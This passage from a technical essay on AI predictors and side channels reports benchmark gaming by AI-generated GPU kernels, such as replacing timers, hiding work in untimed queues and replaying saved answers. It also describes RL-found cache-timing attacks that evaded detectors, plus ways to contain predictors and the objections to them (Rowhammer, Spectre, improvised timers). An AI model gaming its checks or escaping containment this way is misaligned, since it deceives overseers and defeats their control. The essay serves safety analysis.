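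Nobody fully explained how any of these circuits kept time. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical oscillator by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell report similar uncertainty about how Thompson's circuit kept time. It seems to have relied on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

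Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced their evolved radio. A simulation's programmer must decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device, so the search can use only those parts. They name three conditions for a device to develop a sense nobody designed: it operates in the physical world, its components have no fixed roles, and they respond to many kinds of stimulus. Their other example is a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of chemical solution. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the threads grew into an "ear" that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

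### Learning to read a cache by its timing

Like Pask's dish, modern computers have physical properties that a learning system can use. One is the time a processor takes to fetch data. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a program can tell from the delay whether an item was there.

*Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (Nakanishi and Akiyama, 2025) gives a simple example of how a cache leaks information. Suppose a cache has four slots and stores the data from each address in the slot given by the address's remainder after division by four. An attacker reads address 0, waits, and reads it again. If the second read is slow, the attacker can infer that another program has displaced the data by using another address that is a multiple of four. Some encryption programs look up addresses that depend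 on the key, so repeated measurements can reveal the key.

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) turned cache-timing attacks into a guessing game for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In each round, a victim program held a secret address. The learner could time a read from one of its own addresses, make the victim run, or guess the secret. In some versions it could also remove data from the cache. A correct guess earned a reward, a wrong guess brought a penalty, and every step brought a small penalty. The learner started with no examples of attacks and no description of the cache.

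It rediscovered known attacks and found more efficient ones, both in simulated caches and on real processors whose makers had not published the relevant details. Working out one of those details by hand can take up to 100 hours. One new attack, StealthyStreamline, evaded detectors that count slow reads. On real processors it leaked data up to 71 per cent faster than the best earlier attacks of its type.

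Nakanishi and Akiyama later ran AutoCAT on 17 simulated cache designs. On 16 of them, it learned to guess the secret every time, after 1.3 million to 44 million actions. Separate runs on the same design sometimes found fundamentally different attacks. They also describe a successor, MACTA, which trains an attacker and a detector against each other. Its attacks evaded the trained detector more than 99 per cent of the time. By 2026, researchers were using AI agents built on language models for the search. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses them to discover and analyse leaks, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses a team of them to work out the hidden internal design of processors.

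AutoCAT is weaker evidence than the radio experiment that selection finds routes nobody planned. The researchers already knew that cache timing leaks secrets, included timed reads among the learner's possible actions, and rewarded it for extracting the secret. Only the sequences of actions were unplanned. Still, the experiment shows that a learner can discover how to use a timing side channel by trial and error, guided only by a score, and can find several ways to do so on the same machine.

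### Code that beat the stopwatch

Timing became an unintended target when companies began using AI to write faster code for graphics processors, or GPUs. These programs, called kernels, carry out basic operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. A test program runs each new kernel, compares its answer with that of a trusted reference program, measures how long it took, and gives faster kernels better scores.

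In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system of this kind. *The AI CUDA Engineer* describes how language models proposed kernels and an evolutionary process kept the best ones as the basis for further proposals. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders then failed to verify the speed-ups. By 24 February, Sakana had admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the test program, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. A Twitter user had helped identify the problem.

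*KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this type. It comes from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the KernelBench tasks that Sakana used. The reference program writes the right answer to a region of GPU memory. The new kernel calculates nothing, but the test program reads the kernel's output from the same region and gets the answer left there by the reference program. The leftover data acts as an unintended storage channel from the reference program to the kernel.

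Later work by Sakana's researchers showed how much such exploits had inflated the results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speed-ups had reached 50 to 120 times. The flaws included redundant steps that a kernel could skip, so leftover memory explains only part of the difference.

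The fullest count comes from the chip company NVIDIA. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, had AI agents optimise kernels for 235 problems, and their checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, for cheating. These were the commonest methods:

| What the kernel did | Flagged submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back | 259 |
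| Replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times | 134 |
| Moved its work to a queue that the timer didn't cover | 100 |
| Saved its answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs | 67 |

A GPU can work through several queues at once, but the timer recorded only the main one, so a kernel could put the real calculation in another queue and finish the timed part almost immediately. To reuse a saved answer, a kernel had to detect a repeated problem, and some kernels did so by checking the input's memory address. This was an inward route, because a fact about the machine that had nothing to do with the mathematical problem affected the output. Lin and colleagues responded by shifting the addresses slightly before every run. They also have people review the best submissions, because new exploits keep appearing.

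Other groups found the same weaknesses using different equipment and methods. *CANN Bench* (2026) has to guard against hidden work, saved outputs and altered timers on Huawei's Ascend chips. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) times a complete AI system from a separate process, so that work in any queue either adds to the measured delay or results in wrong answers. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports that models can start exploiting measurement loopholes during reinforcement learning, so training can make this behavior part of the model itself.

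Many exploits need no physical route. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six, all of which rely on program structure, such as running a kernel and ignoring its result. The most common method in NVIDIA's count also relied on software, exploiting a lenient accuracy check. Selection favours whatever raises the score most easily, and software loopholes are often easier to find than hardware ones.

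The cheating can also be detected from the chip's maximum speed. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of numbers takes about 137 billion operations. NVIDIA's H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the example's number format, so any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full multiplication.

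### How far the results carry over to a predictor

Engineers scored both the evolved circuits and the cheating kernels on the real machine, so the scores included effects that no model of the machine contained. (AutoCAT could learn in a simulator only because the simulator's developers had included cache timing.) The scores also rewarded partial success. Thompson's search failed when small improvements did not raise the score, and Layzell's found the radio because even a weak, noisy signal did.

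A predictor can easily meet both conditions. Its makers may score it against real outcomes, as with the counterfactual oracle, and the usual scoring rules reward even a small gain in predictability. If they score it against a simulated outcome instead, it can gain only from effects that the simulation contains. It is less clear whether training could detect a very small gain. Thompson warned that tests must be accurate enough that noise doesn't hide small improvements.

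Thompson's and Layzell's searches could arrange hardware components freely, with no clock and no rule that a voltage must count as either 0 or 1. Training a predictor on ordinary digital chips doesn't allow this. It adjusts numbers in a program, and engineers design the chips to make that program give the same results regardless of stray capacitance or nearby PCs. Bird and Layzell's condition that components have no fixed roles is therefore mostly unmet. The kernels are a closer comparison because they ran on ordinary GPUs and exploited running time and the contents of memory, which software can reach without unusual electronics.

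The kernel experiments also leave open whether the flagged submissions came from selection or planning, since counting them doesn't distinguish the two. A genetic algorithm has no representation of a radio, so the evolved radio clearly belongs to case (c). Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about GPUs and timers. A model might move its work to another queue because it predicts that the timer will miss it, which would be closer to case (b), or because similar code scored well before.

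No system in these experiments steered an event in the outside world. The radio used an inward route, picking up waves from the PCs, and Thompson's grey cells acted on their neighbours inside the chip. The scoring did not reward either circuit for changing what the PCs did or who walked into the laboratory. Krueger and colleagues' learners did gain by changing their own future data, but only in a simulated task. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported on supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that had communicated with one another during a test in July, but they did so through software.

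The altered timer comes closest to an outward effect, because those kernels changed the instrument that produced their score, which was outside them. A predictor would do the equivalent if it influenced the program that checks its forecasts instead of the company or price it is forecasting. A causal cut between the message and the event would not cover that route, and the checker usually runs on a computer much closer to the predictor than the event is.

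## Judging whether a training process could select for a side channel

Thompson's and Layzell's searches favoured unplanned physical effects. Training can similarly favour a predictor's side channels, but only if some training step responds to the predictor's influence on the events it forecasts. A short derivation shows which steps respond in this way.

### The two terms of the derivative

Let θ stand for the predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prediction q depends on θ. If the predictor affects the world, the outcome y depends on θ too, so the loss is ℓ(q(θ), y(θ)). By the chain rule,

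dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂q)(dq/dθ) + (∂ℓ/∂y)(dy/dθ)

The first product, the forecast term, measures how much a change in the weights lowers the loss by improving the prediction of a given outcome. The second, the outcome term, measures how much the change lowers the loss by altering the outcome itself. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this formula for data that shift smoothly with the weights.

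The outcome term includes every route from the weights to the event. In the earlier notation Y = f(M, S, U), where M is the message and S is everything else the run does,

dy/dθ = (∂f/∂M)(dM/dθ) + (∂f/∂S)(dS/dθ)

A cut that fixes the message removes the part with M but leaves the part with S, so a training step that responds to the outcome term can favour a side channel that nobody has listed.

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the calculations that produced it. When the dataset is fixed, y is a stored number that was recorded before training began, so the training run cannot affect it by any route, physical or otherwise. So dy/dθ is zero, and only the forecast term remains.

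With live data, the outcome can depend on the weights, but backpropagation still leaves this dependence out of the gradient because it can't differentiate through the outside world. The gradient would include it only if engineers added a differentiable model of how the world responds.

For a yes-or-no event, the probability p takes the place of y. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error of a stated probability, the derivative of the expected loss is

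2(q − p)(dq/dθ) + (1 − 2q)(dp/dθ)

Once a predictor is accurate, q equals p and the forecast term is zero. A training step that responds to the whole derivative can then lower the expected loss only by changing the event's probability. At q = 0.8, for example, raising that probability by 0.01 lowers the expected loss by 0.006.

Leaving out the outcome term doesn't stop the predictor from affecting the world. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a prediction θ moves the average outcome to εθ. The error is smallest at θ = 0, but ordinary gradient descent changes θ in proportion to (ε − 1)θ. If ε is 0.5, the predictions shrink to zero. If ε is 1.5, each prediction produces an outcome farther from zero, training moves the next prediction towards that outcome, and the error grows. The predictor then has a large influence on the outcome, even though training didn't select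 for influence.

Treutlein and Hudson found that training that ignores the outcome term leads to fixed points, which are predictions that are accurate once their own effects are taken into account. A fixed point can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the forecast term does not favour one fixed point over another for being easier to predict.

This difference was central to an online discussion of *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. The post raised the concern that a system trained to fill in missing data might give manipulative answers once people placed it in an interactive setting. A commenter replied that gradient descent would discourage this, because a manipulative output is less accurate when the system produces it, even if it makes later predictions easier. The derivative supports the commenter's view of what training selects for, which is case (c), but it doesn't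 settle case (b), in which the predictor plans to use the effects of its outputs.

Other training methods do respond to the outcome term, and none of them needs to represent the route by which a run affects the result. In reinforcement learning, a reward that depends on a live result already includes whatever the run did to that result. Evolutionary search and choosing saved versions by live accuracy also compare complete results. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes similar methods that modify the current model and observe how its live error changes.

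### Krueger and colleagues' tests

Experiments that Krueger and colleagues published in 2020 clearly demonstrate the difference. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. They say that an incentive for such a shift is present if causing the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

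In the test with two random numbers described earlier, adding population-based training led learners to influence their own data. The copying step evaluated each learner only by its loss on the last round before copying, and more frequent copying made this influence more likely.

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would mean that it was giving up present reward to improve its own future conditions.

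Ordinary learners defected, as intended. With population-based training and a large population, learners often cooperated, even when copying took place after every round. This was surprising, because selection based on a single round's score should not favor a move whose benefit comes in a later round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it can because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its present score includes the benefit of that earlier move.

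They supported this explanation with a simpler learner that had no copying step. It used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the better one. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. This depended on a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always defected. Still, the test shows that scoring only the immediate result doesn't always remove an incentive to change later results.

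The last experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article increased users' interest in similar ones, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared the results with and without copying. Copying improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When the researchers compared learners of equal accuracy, copying caused more change above 60 per cent accuracy and less change below it. This suggests that a weak predictor could pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

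Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its usual level in both small tests. In the least favourable setting, with ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still reached 20 per cent. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which would be false for predictors that share an electricity grid or a market.

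Much of the later research on performative prediction deliberately tries to include the outcome term, because doing so improves live performance. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example in which ordinary retraining settles at exactly twice the best value. Its method compares recent deployments to estimate how the data change with the weights, then adds the missing term. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension to worlds that respond gradually. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same two terms when the data's response is unknown.

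Izzo and colleagues' method needs records from at least as many deployments as the model has weights, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Choosing the better of two versions requires only two deployments, so selection is a more likely way for the outcome term to enter the training of a large predictor.

### From pretraining to the surviving product

Engineers usually train a predictor in several stages, so judging a training pipeline requires checking at each stage whether the score depends on anything the predictor could still change.

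In pretraining, a model usually learns to predict stored text. Engineers also try different settings and keep those with the lowest error on text they have set aside. This selects among settings, but it can't change the stored text. Training could, however, affect data that arrived during the run. For example, a training job that drew tens of megawatts could affect local electricity prices while engineers compared settings on a live feed of those prices.

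During tuning, the source of the reward matters more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning would respond to an outcome term, but there is none when the answers were known before training. There is one when the questions are open and the reward depends on what later happens. If the model writes out its reasoning, the reward strengthens the whole text, including any part that made the run longer, so it can shape running time directly.

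Human ratings are a less obvious live result. A rater who waits ten minutes for an answer may think it more careful or may lose patience. Training could then adjust the running time to suit the raters, even if the question is about something that happened years ago.

Engineers next choose among checkpoints, the versions saved during training. If they compare the checkpoints on stored questions, the checkpoints can't affect the outcomes. If they release several and keep the one with the best live accuracy, they select on the outcome term. Picking the best of eight checkpoints supplies at most three bits of information, which is too little to build a complicated strategy from nothing but enough to favour a simple habit that one of the eight already has, such as running longer on certain questions.

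Retraining on later data can create a feedback loop without rewarding influence itself. Suppose a predictor gives small companies a high chance of failure and takes longer to assess them. Creditors notice the delays, and more of the companies fail. The next training run treats those failures as fixed data, and the new predictor learns that small companies often fail. If the first predictor had forecast survival, the data might have supported that forecast instead. Retraining can entrench whichever forecast came first, but it doesn't favour forecasts for making the world easier to predict.

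The last selection may happen outside engineering. Customers stay with the forecasting service that has the best record, and its owner reuses the weights, data or methods in the next version. This selects on live results even if training never used them. It is slow because companies make few such decisions and consider price and convenience as well as accuracy.

### A rule against rewarding consequences

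Bengio and colleagues try to exclude selection for side channels from the start. They propose a predictor that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of prior probabilities and a fixed body of evidence. In Requirement 3.36, they require that the objective, the update rule and the checkpoint rule contain no signal that favours or penalises a predictor for the "downstream consequences of deploying its answers". This covers actual, predicted and desired consequences.

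The predictor is still allowed to learn about consequences. It can answer a question about what would happen if someone published a certain forecast. Training can penalise a wrong answer, but it must not penalise an answer because publishing it would lead to a bad result. A separate layer of software, the guardrail, decides whether to release an answer that might do harm. The results of releasing answers may enter the training data only in a later run.

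Definition 5.2 expresses the same idea mathematically. It uses shuffles, written σ, which rearrange possible futures without changing the past or the prior probabilities. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives to statement y given x, then the predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every permitted shuffle. An objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). A training process is invariant if shuffling the predictor both before and after a training step leaves the probability of that step unchanged. Bengio and colleagues require this only of the objective and the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly have lopsided errors.

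Suppose training rewarded predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely futures. Swapping the futures would then change which predictors training rewarded, so the objective would fail the test.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one place left or right at each step. Its chance of moving right is whatever probability the predictor publishes, limited to between one quarter and three quarters, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to 5 by publishing three quarters when the marker is below 5 and one quarter when it is above, and its forecasts would all still be accurate.

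Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle, so if an invariant predictor publishes three quarters at −3, it must publish one quarter at 3. The predictor that steers to 5 publishes three quarters at both, so it isn't invariant. But a predictor that steers to 0 is invariant under this swap, because swapping left and right leaves its behaviour unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express, which they don't analyse.

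Many real forecasts have less symmetry than the random walk. A shuffle has to preserve probabilities, so it can't swap an event that has an 80 per cent chance with its opposite. The definition may still restrict finer rearrangements of the chance factors behind the event, but it no longer gives the simple protection that mirroring gives the random walk.

### Whether fixed data also covers the effects of computing

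Requirement 3.36 refers to the consequences of deploying answers. Read literally, it would permit a checkpoint rule that favoured a predictor because its long runs worried creditors, since that effect comes from computing the answer rather than deploying it. The training method proposed by Bengio and colleagues is stricter, because the objective and the updates should depend only on the prior and the fixed dataset. If engineers follow that rule, dy/dθ is zero for heat, bills and delays as well as for answers.

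Even when the data is fixed, the computation can affect selection in some ways. It can change the recorded loss, as when the kernels described earlier replaced the timer that measured them. Engineers may also discard runs that crash or cost too much, or prefer the version that learns fastest. These choices would not usually favour influence over a forecast event, but they can make a particular pattern of running time or power use more common.

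A predictor that searches the web during training also receives data that its surroundings can change. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to use tools only to reduce errors on the current question, and would treat the results as context. They say their analysis would not cover training on live interaction and feedback.

Selection between training runs is a larger gap, because Requirement 3.36 applies to the rules that a training process uses. A company could train five predictors, satisfy the requirement each time, and then keep the one with the best live record. To close this gap, the requirement would have to cover the whole product line, including decisions that managers make without any algorithm.

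### What the safety bound leaves out

The central safety result in Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof divides predictors into bands with similar training losses. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The proof applies this limit to each band and adds up the results. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

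They expect R_shell to be tiny for serious harms because such harms require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 chatbot replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all, though the theorem itself doesn't assume independence. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training specifically favours the dangerous predictors, though some could become more common through an accidental correlation with accuracy.

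This reasoning is weaker for side channels, because a habit of running longer doesn't require coordination between thousands of answers. If half of all untrained predictors had the habit, R_shell for that habit would be at least one half. C_bad can't be below 1, so the bound would allow a probability of at least one half, which is too high to be reassuring. The argument gives more reassurance about an elaborate plan that uses side channels than about a small and steady influence.

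The definition of danger also leaves out most effects of computing. It compares the risk of harm when the system releases its predictions with the risk when it withholds all of them. But the predictor has to run before the guardrail can decide whether to withhold its predictions, so its heat, cost and running time can be the same in both cases, and the comparison doesn't count them. A cut that replaces the message with a blank page leaves out the same effects.

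Bengio and colleagues state several other limits. They set requirements for preparing the training data but don't supply a finished algorithm. They think the formal invariance is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour, and they leave its exact relationship to Requirement 3.36 for later work. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would not show that it is small. The bound applies to a single predictor and excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors.

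### How faint an effect selection can find

Even if a stage responds to live outcomes, it may have too little data to favour a small influence. In the electricity example, a long run raised the probability of a high price from 0.800 to 0.802. A direct test would assign long and short runs at random and compare how often the price was high. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* reports a pilot study that used randomisation to look for feedback from a predictor in a search engine.

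The number of forecasts needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the starting probability and δ is the change. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.002,

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.16/0.000004 ≈ 627,000

The two groups together need about 1.25 million forecasts. Detecting an effect one tenth as large would take 100 times as many. Detecting the much larger effect in the creditors example, from 50 to 80 per cent, would take fewer than 50 forecasts in each group.

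A selection process compares scores instead of counting events, but it needs about the same number of forecasts. If a predictor states the correct probability p, its Brier score is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. These differ by |1 − 2p|, so the standard deviation of the score is

|1 − 2p| × √(p(1 − p))

Changing the probability by a small amount δ changes the expected score by about |1 − 2p| × δ. The formula for n divides the square of the standard deviation by the square of the gain, so |1 − 2p| cancels and n stays the same. In the electricity example, the gain is 0.0012 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so n is again about 627,000.

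The version that runs longer can score better even if its forecasts don't account for its effect on the outcome. If both versions always forecast 0.800, the longer-running one still improves its expected score by 0.0012 by raising the true probability to 0.802.

The equivalence fails near a probability of 0.5, where the score hardly changes but a direct count could still reveal the effect. It also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the events start with a probability of 0.8 and half with 0.2, the gains and losses from always running longer cancel out, so selection on the average score would not favour it, although a direct test could still detect its influence.

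The time needed for 1.25 million forecasts depends on how often independent results arrive:

| Independent forecasts | Time for both groups |
|---|---|
| One a night | About 3,400 years |
| One an hour | About 143 years |
| A million a day | About 30 hours |

These figures assume that each forecast concerns a separate event whose result is independent of the others, given its probability. A million forecasts of tonight's price in one region produce only one result. Partial dependence also increases the number of forecasts needed. Suppose a service makes a million forecasts a day in groups of 1,000 related events, with a correlation of 0.01 between results in the same group. If each group gets either all long runs or all short ones, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, and the comparison takes about two weeks instead of 30 hours.

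Selection can also act on evidence that would be too weak for a scientific test. With only 10,000 forecasts for each version, the one that runs longer would win about 64 per cent of comparisons if the two were otherwise equal. Engineers might start with a large population in which 1 per cent of versions run longer. In each round, they pair the versions at random, compare them on 10,000 new forecasts each, and copy the winner over the loser. If every copy keeps the trait, more than half of the population will have it after 19 rounds.

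## Closing the routes, and what each protection assumes

Selection can spread a habit such as running longer only if longer runs change the event that the predictor is forecasting. Engineers who can't rule out that kind of selection can instead try to make every run look the same from outside, so that nothing the predictor does while computing can affect the event. In the earlier notation, S(c) becomes a constant, s₀. This doesn't require making a run undetectable, which is close to impossible.

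### Making every run look the same from outside

Running time should be fixed first because so many people and programs respond to it. The operators choose a slot, say ten minutes, and release every answer when it ends. Creditors then learn nothing by timing the service, and the predictor no longer gains by taking longer over weak companies. Random delays are a poor substitute because an observer can average them out.

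The slot has to be longer than almost every run. If runs average two minutes but a few take nearly ten, ten-minute slots need five times as much machine time. The operators must also stop any run that exceeds the slot. Because a missing answer would reveal the overrun, they can release an older model's forecast in its place, without marking it as a substitute. Overrunning then changes only the message, which the causal cut already covers.

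Fixed slots also depend on a system that keeps time reliably. Reliable timing is hard to prove even for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) with unusually thorough correctness proofs. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, points out that those proofs show the kernel behaves as specified, but not that it does so in time. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a tool that can now analyse the whole kernel's worst-case running time, but the results aren't meaningful yet because the tool uses placeholder values for the delays of individual instructions. A forecasting service can avoid most of this difficulty by having a separate machine hold the answers and release them by its own clock. An error of a few milliseconds won't matter, because creditors respond to differences of minutes.

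A machine that finishes after two minutes and then sits idle still reveals its running time through its power draw. To hide this, the operators have to fill the rest of the slot with dummy calculations that draw about as much power as the real ones. Suppose a machine draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.2 when idle. Two busy minutes and eight idle ones use 0.06 kilowatt-hours, while ten busy minutes use 0.17, nearly three times as much. A power cap is cheaper, but the predictor can still vary its consumption below the cap.

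Levelling the power draw can increase the computer's total effect on the world while removing the predictor's control over that effect. In the electricity example, every run would draw the extra 20 megawatts, so the chance of a high price with a blank page would always be 0.802. The predictor would gain nothing by running longer, but everyone would face slightly higher prices. Similarly, a flat fee per question charges the customer the same amount for every run. This hides the run's actual cost from the customer, but the owner still pays the real bill and may react to it.

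If giving every question its own slot is impractical, the operators can release a day's answers together, but they must do so at a set hour. If the batch goes out when the last run finishes, one slow run delays all the answers and everybody can see the delay. With a daily release, some forecasts will be almost a day old when people read them. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, suggest a stricter version for very capable systems, in which the system may answer only a few yes-or-no questions and its answers are shuffled before release. This limits how much information the answers can carry, but the machine's electricity use can still leak information.

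Running the predictor on separate hardware means it no longer shares queues and caches with other people's work. The drawback is that the machine stands idle between questions. Separate hardware helps most when the forecast is about the shared computers themselves, as with the online shop that had to process its orders by midnight. The protection depends on the machines sharing nothing else that matters, but two computers in one building usually have the same power supply and cooling system.

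Shielding and distance block radio waves, sound and heat. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) notes that technology to suppress revealing radio emissions exists, but few people outside the military use it. Shielding assumes that the signal has to cross the shield as radio or sound. That assumption failed in the laptop microphone research summarised in Schneier on Security's *Side Channels Are Common* (2024), where an ordinary voice call carried the leak to the listener. Removing the microphone would have helped more than putting the laptop in a metal room with a network cable running into it.

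### Deterministic execution

Inward routes also matter. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it. If it could tell from the machine's load or the time of day that people would read an answer, it would have no reason to make that answer accurate. Two copies of a predictor could also receive each other's signals through an inward route.

The main remedy is deterministic execution, in which the same program with the same inputs always produces the same output. Babcock and colleagues want developers to be able to treat an AI's entire operation as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. Any randomness must come from a recorded starting number, called a seed, and the AI must not be able to extract more randomness from race conditions between its operations. It gets no clock, no network connection and no readings from the machine's sensors.

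Determinism also helps close an outward route, the logs, which can reveal an erased forecast. If a run is exactly repeatable, the operators can keep only its inputs and seed, under seal, and recreate the full record once the outcome is known. They have to schedule the repeat run independently of the forecast, since it also draws power and costs money.

### The argument that inward routes can be closed

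In *Side-channels*, a post dated 12 December 2022, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argues that engineers can close inward routes even though they can never fully close outward ones (GreaterWrong, 2022).

It compares an attacker outside a computation with one inside. The outside attacker can use any physical method. They can change the computation by opening the computer and attaching electrodes to the wires that lead to its memory. They can learn about it with an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor. Distance is the best defence, but timing information travels as far as the answers do.

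The inside attacker is part of a mathematical function. If the computer calculates that function correctly, the result depends only on the inputs, whatever the machine or its location. The attacker can therefore learn only what the inputs reveal, and perhaps that somebody had enough computing power to run the function. It can still affect the outside world through its answer, or by making the function easier or harder to compute, so determinism leaves the running-time route open.

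The post sets two conditions. The first is a sandbox with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access, randomness or other source of unpredictable behaviour. The second is training data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different minds, such as games of Go that a program plays against itself.

A predictor of bankruptcies or elections can't meet the second condition, because it needs data about the real world. From that data it can learn that computers use electricity and that creditors are nervous. Determinism can stop it only from learning about its own run as it happens, such as how hot the processor is or how long the last step took. That's a narrower protection than the post claims for an AI trained only on Go, but it still removes the feedback a predictor would need to adjust a side channel during a run.

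### Memory errors, rounding and improvised timers

Real computers sometimes make mistakes that can depend on their surroundings, and one exploitable fault would be enough to open an inward route. One commenter on *Side-channels* pointed out that cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and that attackers have exploited processor bugs, heat-related errors and the electrical charge in memory cells.

In reply, davidad cited a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. At those rates, we would expect between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the whole run, so there were most likely none. We would expect between 0.02 and 6 in a training run 100 times as large. But these faults are random, and no algorithm can amplify a few random bits into knowledge about life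 on Earth.

Those figures cover accidental faults. The other objections concern information that the program could obtain deliberately:

- **Rounding errors.** Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can matter. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If eight processor cores each add up part of a list, the rounding errors in the total can reveal how the machine divided the work. A commenter thought this might help an AI guess the type of computer and then attack it. In reply, davidad argued that binary arithmetic is a natural choice that many alien engineers would also make, so it reveals little about our world. The commenter answered that every detail of the number format adds a few more bits.
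- **Leaky processors.** The commenter v redex cited Spectre, a family of attacks in which a sandboxed program learns data it has no permission to read. The processor starts work on instructions before it knows whether they are needed, and this leaves traces that the program can detect. The reply was that such attacks rely on timers or other unpredictable functions, which a deterministic sandbox doesn't provide. Blockchain programs already run in such sandboxes, because every computer on the network has to get the same result.
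- **Improvised timers.** A further comment called that reply circular, because a program might build its own clock. The example was Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. Suppose a program inserts an instruction between the accesses and counts how many repetitions it takes to flip a bit. The count might reveal how long the instruction took. The commenter didn't claim that this would work, only that nobody had ruled out something like it.
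- **Parallel computing.** Large AI systems use thousands of processors at once, and some fast training methods let them update shared numbers without waiting for one another. The results then depend on timing. According to davidad, modern large-scale training already avoids such methods for other reasons, and full determinism on graphics processors would take effort but wouldn't noticeably slow the work.

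The rounding objection is correct but matters little for a predictor. The machine's number format is the same on every run, so it carries no information about tonight's electricity price or who is waiting for the answer. Knowing the format would be more useful for attacking the sandbox. Rowhammer is the more serious objection. Babcock and colleagues note that attackers have used it to corrupt memory from inside a JavaScript interpreter, which is supposed to keep programs away from the hardware. In such an attack, the hardware fails to carry out the function correctly, so davidad's conclusion doesn't apply.

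A further precaution is to run the same calculation on two machines of different ages or in different places and discard the answer if the outputs differ by even one bit. This doubles the amount of computation. The comparison would detect an improvised timer whose readings differed between the machines and affected the answer, but not a hardware fault that both machines share.

### Proofs stop where their models stop

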